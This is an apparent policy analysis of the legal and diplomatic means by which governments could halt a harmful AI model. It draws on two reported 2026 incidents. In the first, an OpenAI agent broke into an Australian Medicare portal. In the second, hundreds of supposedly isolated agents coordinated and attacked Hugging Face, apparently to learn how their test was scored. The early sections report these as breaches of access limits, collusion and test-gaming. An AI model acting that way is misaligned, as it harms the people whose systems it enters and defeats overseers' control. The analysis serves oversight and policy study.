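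Export controls do not give the government a general power to halt a model. Under the June directive, Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using and training both models, and the company could have served American customers if it had been able to identify them reliably. Cutting off foreigners' access would not stop an escaped system running on servers in Texas. The bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown is meant to fill this gap.

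The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might spot a dangerous model before the government did, but the company would still decide whether to stop it.

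## The breaches by OpenAI's agents in 2026 and what the injured states could do

The European Commission and the American government both depend on companies to carry out their orders. OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI cooperated afterwards, but both break-ins were over before it knew about them, and Australia would have had few good options if the company had refused to help.

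### The two break-ins

In June OpenAI tested an internal model by having it research medical spending. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that an Australian minister released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the retrieved material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

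OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to tell Australia, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first read the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time, and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

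The July attack took place during an OpenAI test of hacking ability and involved far more agents. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

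| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Victim finds out | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 16 July |
| Public disclosure | 24 September, by the Australian government | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Who acted | Services Australia closed the portal | OpenAI moved to contain the agents |
| Time from the start of the break-in to that action | 88 days | 9 days |
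| Votes needed | None | None |
| If nobody decides | OpenAI's models keep running | The same |
| Target of any intervention | A company | A company |

Nobody stopped the Medicare agent while it was working, because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI presumably would not have sent that email if it had meant to defy Australia. Voting rules made no difference in June, because nobody yet had a case to put to a vote.

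### What Australia learned afterwards

The government's first account was too reassuring. In September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the agent's contacts with three other official websites as "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to get. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state websites.

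OpenAI has also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The week before the hearing, it said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents. Kwon said the company had delayed telling the victims because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to warn people even if its information was incomplete.

The Australian government was slow as well. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute first heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. A security official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials had rated the incident "low" in impact, which was probably fair, but the same delay could have been disastrous if the agent had still been active in a hospital network.

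The parliamentary committee sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

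On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its officials. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The legislation is due in 2027 and should help Australia find out about breaches sooner, but a penalty would not by itself switch off a model on a server in another country.

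### If OpenAI had refused to act

If the agent had kept returning to Medicare's systems and OpenAI had refused to stop it, Australia could first have protected itself, as it did when it closed the portal. This needs nobody's consent and takes an evening. Closing a little-used statistics website causes almost no disruption, but a hospital that disconnects its network may have to turn patients away.

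**Criminal law.** Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out, and it can apply to a hacker abroad who gets into an Australian computer. But the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models did things it did not intend. Prosecutors would have had a much better case if OpenAI had knowingly let the agent carry on. By November the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

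The government is considering a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop one's own model from causing harm, which would make intent less important. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But a conviction would probably result in a fine, and American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments.

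**Market bans.** Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 and could do the same to OpenAI's. A nationwide ban would probably need new legislation. Like a withdrawal from the EU market, it would leave OpenAI's servers running, and the Medicare agent was an internal model with no Australian customers. The lost sales would put some pressure on OpenAI, but Australia has only about 27 million people. OpenAI would lose far more sales if the EU and Japan joined the ban.

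**Sanctions.** Australia's foreign minister can freeze the assets of people and companies involved in a significant cyber incident, without a vote in parliament or at the UN. Australia first used this power in January 2024, against a Russian it held responsible for the theft of data on 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. A year later it sanctioned a Russian company that had hosted the stolen data. Sanctions on OpenAI would be legally similar if the incident was serious enough, but they would make it a crime for thousands of Australian businesses to pay for ChatGPT and would start a quarrel with the United States, Australia's most important ally.

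**Help from the United States.** American officials could search OpenAI's offices, seek a court order or threaten the company with export controls. Australia and the United States have treaties on sharing evidence, but a request under these would produce records, not a shutdown. If the White House wouldn't help, Australia might also sue in California. American law lets victims of some computer intrusions ask a federal court for an order to stop them, and foreign governments can generally bring civil cases there. A judge can issue a temporary order within days. OpenAI would contest it, perhaps by arguing again that it had not intended the intrusion, but an American court can enforce its orders against an American company.

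Australia would be in a stronger position if the servers were on its territory, where its police could seize them with a warrant. The government is encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects to gain "access and influence". But President Trump may not allow them to do so. He said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he does this, fewer countries will host American models and more will have to ask Washington to act for them.

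### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

Australia could take countermeasures against the United States only if the United States had broken international law. The United States would have done so if OpenAI's intrusion legally counted as an act of the American state. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out when private conduct counts as an act of a state.

A state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private bodies that exercise public powers it has given them, such as a company that runs a prison. It is also responsible for a company that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control narrowly. In 1986 the court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' atrocities, because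 there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

By that standard, a government does not become responsible for an AI company's hacking by regulating the company, buying its products or owning its shares. Nothing suggests that American officials told OpenAI to test its agent on Medicare, so the breach was OpenAI's alone. The United States would have been responsible if one of its intelligence agencies had ordered the operation, or if the agent had belonged to a government laboratory.

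A state can also become responsible for private conduct by later adopting it as its own. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's government endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the Court ruled that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. Australia could have made the same argument if American officials had learned that OpenAI's agent still had access to Australian systems and had themselves used that access to spy.

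The legal test is of little use without evidence of who did what. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* quotes a submission in which police predict that AI will blur the distinction between state-sponsored activity and crime. OpenAI identified its own agents in both of the 2026 cases, but a government using a private company as a front would not do the same.

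### What the home state has to prevent

Even if a company's conduct is not attributable to its home state, that state may have broken its own duty to prevent harm to others, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and dozens of sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

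The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a state that tries and fails has not necessarily broken it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, applies the duty to operations that a state knows or should know about and that have serious consequences. Its experts did not think states had to monitor their networks for threats. Some governments doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace.

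The United States probably did not break this duty in June, because the damage was minor and there is no sign that its government knew what the agent was doing. A home state may thus be legally safer if it knows less. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such breaches. If they had to report them to their home government, that government could no longer claim ignorance.

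The injured state can also send a warning, after which the other state can no longer plead ignorance. If Australia had told Washington that the agent was inside hospital systems and OpenAI would not stop it, the United States would have had to do what it reasonably could. It might have replied that American law gave it no quick way to shut the system down. An arbitral tribunal rejected a similar excuse from Britain in 1872. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard had built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain had failed to stop it from leaving. The tribunal did not accept the weakness of British law as an excuse and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. Britain had agreed to special rules for that case, so the precedent is not conclusive, but the United States would find it awkward to reject.

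Many home states would have the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's regulation of AI.

The duty falls mostly on the states from whose territory the attack is launched. If it is binding, then when the Canadian company's model attacks Japanese hospitals from servers in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil, those three governments clearly have to act once they know. It is less clear that Canada has to act, since none of the servers are there, even though it may be the only government that can give the company's managers an order they have to obey.

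### When the host state is "unwilling or unable"

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would let an injured state use force against a private attacker without the host state's consent or a Security Council vote. The United States relied on the doctrine in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Australia made the same argument to the Security Council when it joined the air campaign in 2015.

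Supporters argue that a state should not have to tolerate attacks just because the attackers live in a country that is too weak or too sympathetic to stop them. Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, point out that the UN Charter does not mention the doctrine, and they fear that powerful states will use it to enter weaker ones at will. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against rebels based in Congo because their attacks were not attributable to Congo, but it left open whether a state may respond in self-defence to large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

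Even on the supporters' view, a state may use force only if an armed attack has occurred or is imminent. Reading file names on a statistics portal falls far short of that. If the Canadian company's model killed hundreds of Japanese patients, Ireland would probably disconnect the servers when Japan asked, so Japan would have no case for using force there. If Malaysia refused such a request, Japan would have a case that the United States might accept but Brazil would not.

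The injured state decides for itself whether the host is unwilling or unable. In 2011 the United States killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling the Pakistani government first, because it feared somebody would warn him. A state could make the same argument about a dangerous model, since any warning might give the operator time to copy it elsewhere. The worry is reasonable, but accepting it would let a government skip notifying the host, which is the step most likely to reveal a false alarm.

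The doctrine also works badly against strong countries. If American officials lack the legal power to shut down an escaped system quickly, the United States might technically be "unable" to stop one, but no Australian government would use force in Texas on that basis.

### Companies and states as targets

The home state's attitude matters more than whether the target is a company or a state.

| Target | Decision needed | Likely obstacle |
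|---|---|---|
| A company whose home state cooperates | An order by the home state's government or courts; host states may have to act on servers abroad | Nobody notices in time, or the home state lacks a quick legal power |
| A company whose home state protects it | Host states' orders, or a Security Council order to disconnect foreign servers; each injured state can impose its own bans and sanctions | A veto by the home state or its ally; servers in the home state keep running |
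| A project of a state without a veto | Security Council measures, with nine votes and no veto; otherwise another state decides alone to use force | A veto by an ally; armed resistance and hidden copies |
| A project of a permanent member | That government's own agreement; otherwise another state decides alone to sabotage it | The member's veto, and the risk of war with a nuclear power |

The 2026 OpenAI case belongs in the first row. The company acted against its own agents once it had identified them, so no council had to meet. If it had refused, a willing American government could have gone to court. Better detection and a faster national shutdown power would therefore have helped Australia more than any reform of the Security Council.

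A company protected by its home state is in some ways harder to deal with than a state's own project. A government is automatically responsible for what its own laboratory does, so the injured states can take countermeasures against it. If the laboratory is private, they first have to show that the government controlled it or failed in its duty to stop it. A government could exploit this by leaving its most aggressive work to a company and denying any knowledge of it.

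But companies are also easier to put pressure on than a military project in a bunker, because they have foreign customers, bank accounts, insurers and often foreign servers, none of which their home state can fully protect. If China shielded a company whose model had attacked Australia, it could veto a Security Council order, but it could not stop Australia and its allies from banning the company's products, or Malaysia from seizing the company's servers in Kuala Lumpur.

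Sanctions on a company can leave the dangerous system running in its home country. A protected company in a permanent member state then differs little in practice from a state project, because outsiders can stop either one only by persuading the government or risking a war with it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Persuasion would at least be easier if the two leading AI powers could reach each other quickly. In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. U.S. and Chinese officials had already talked about AI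 shortly before the summit, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

The channel may not be working yet. In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any use of it.

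Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Trump said afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. Despite these talks, there seems to be no public record of a formal session of the new dialogue.

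A channel for warnings does not authorise anybody to intervene, and the announcements mention no duty to shut anything down. A warning could still help a government that wants to cooperate but has not noticed the problem, as the American government may not have in June. If China warned the United States that an American company's agents were inside a Chinese power grid, the United States could no longer claim ignorance. If the United States then clearly refused to act, China would also have better grounds for calling it unwilling, which might prevent a misunderstanding or hasten a confrontation.

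The new channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Other countries have no place on the channel. If a Chinese company's agent broke into Medicare next, Australia would have to call Beijing itself or ask Washington to pass on the message.
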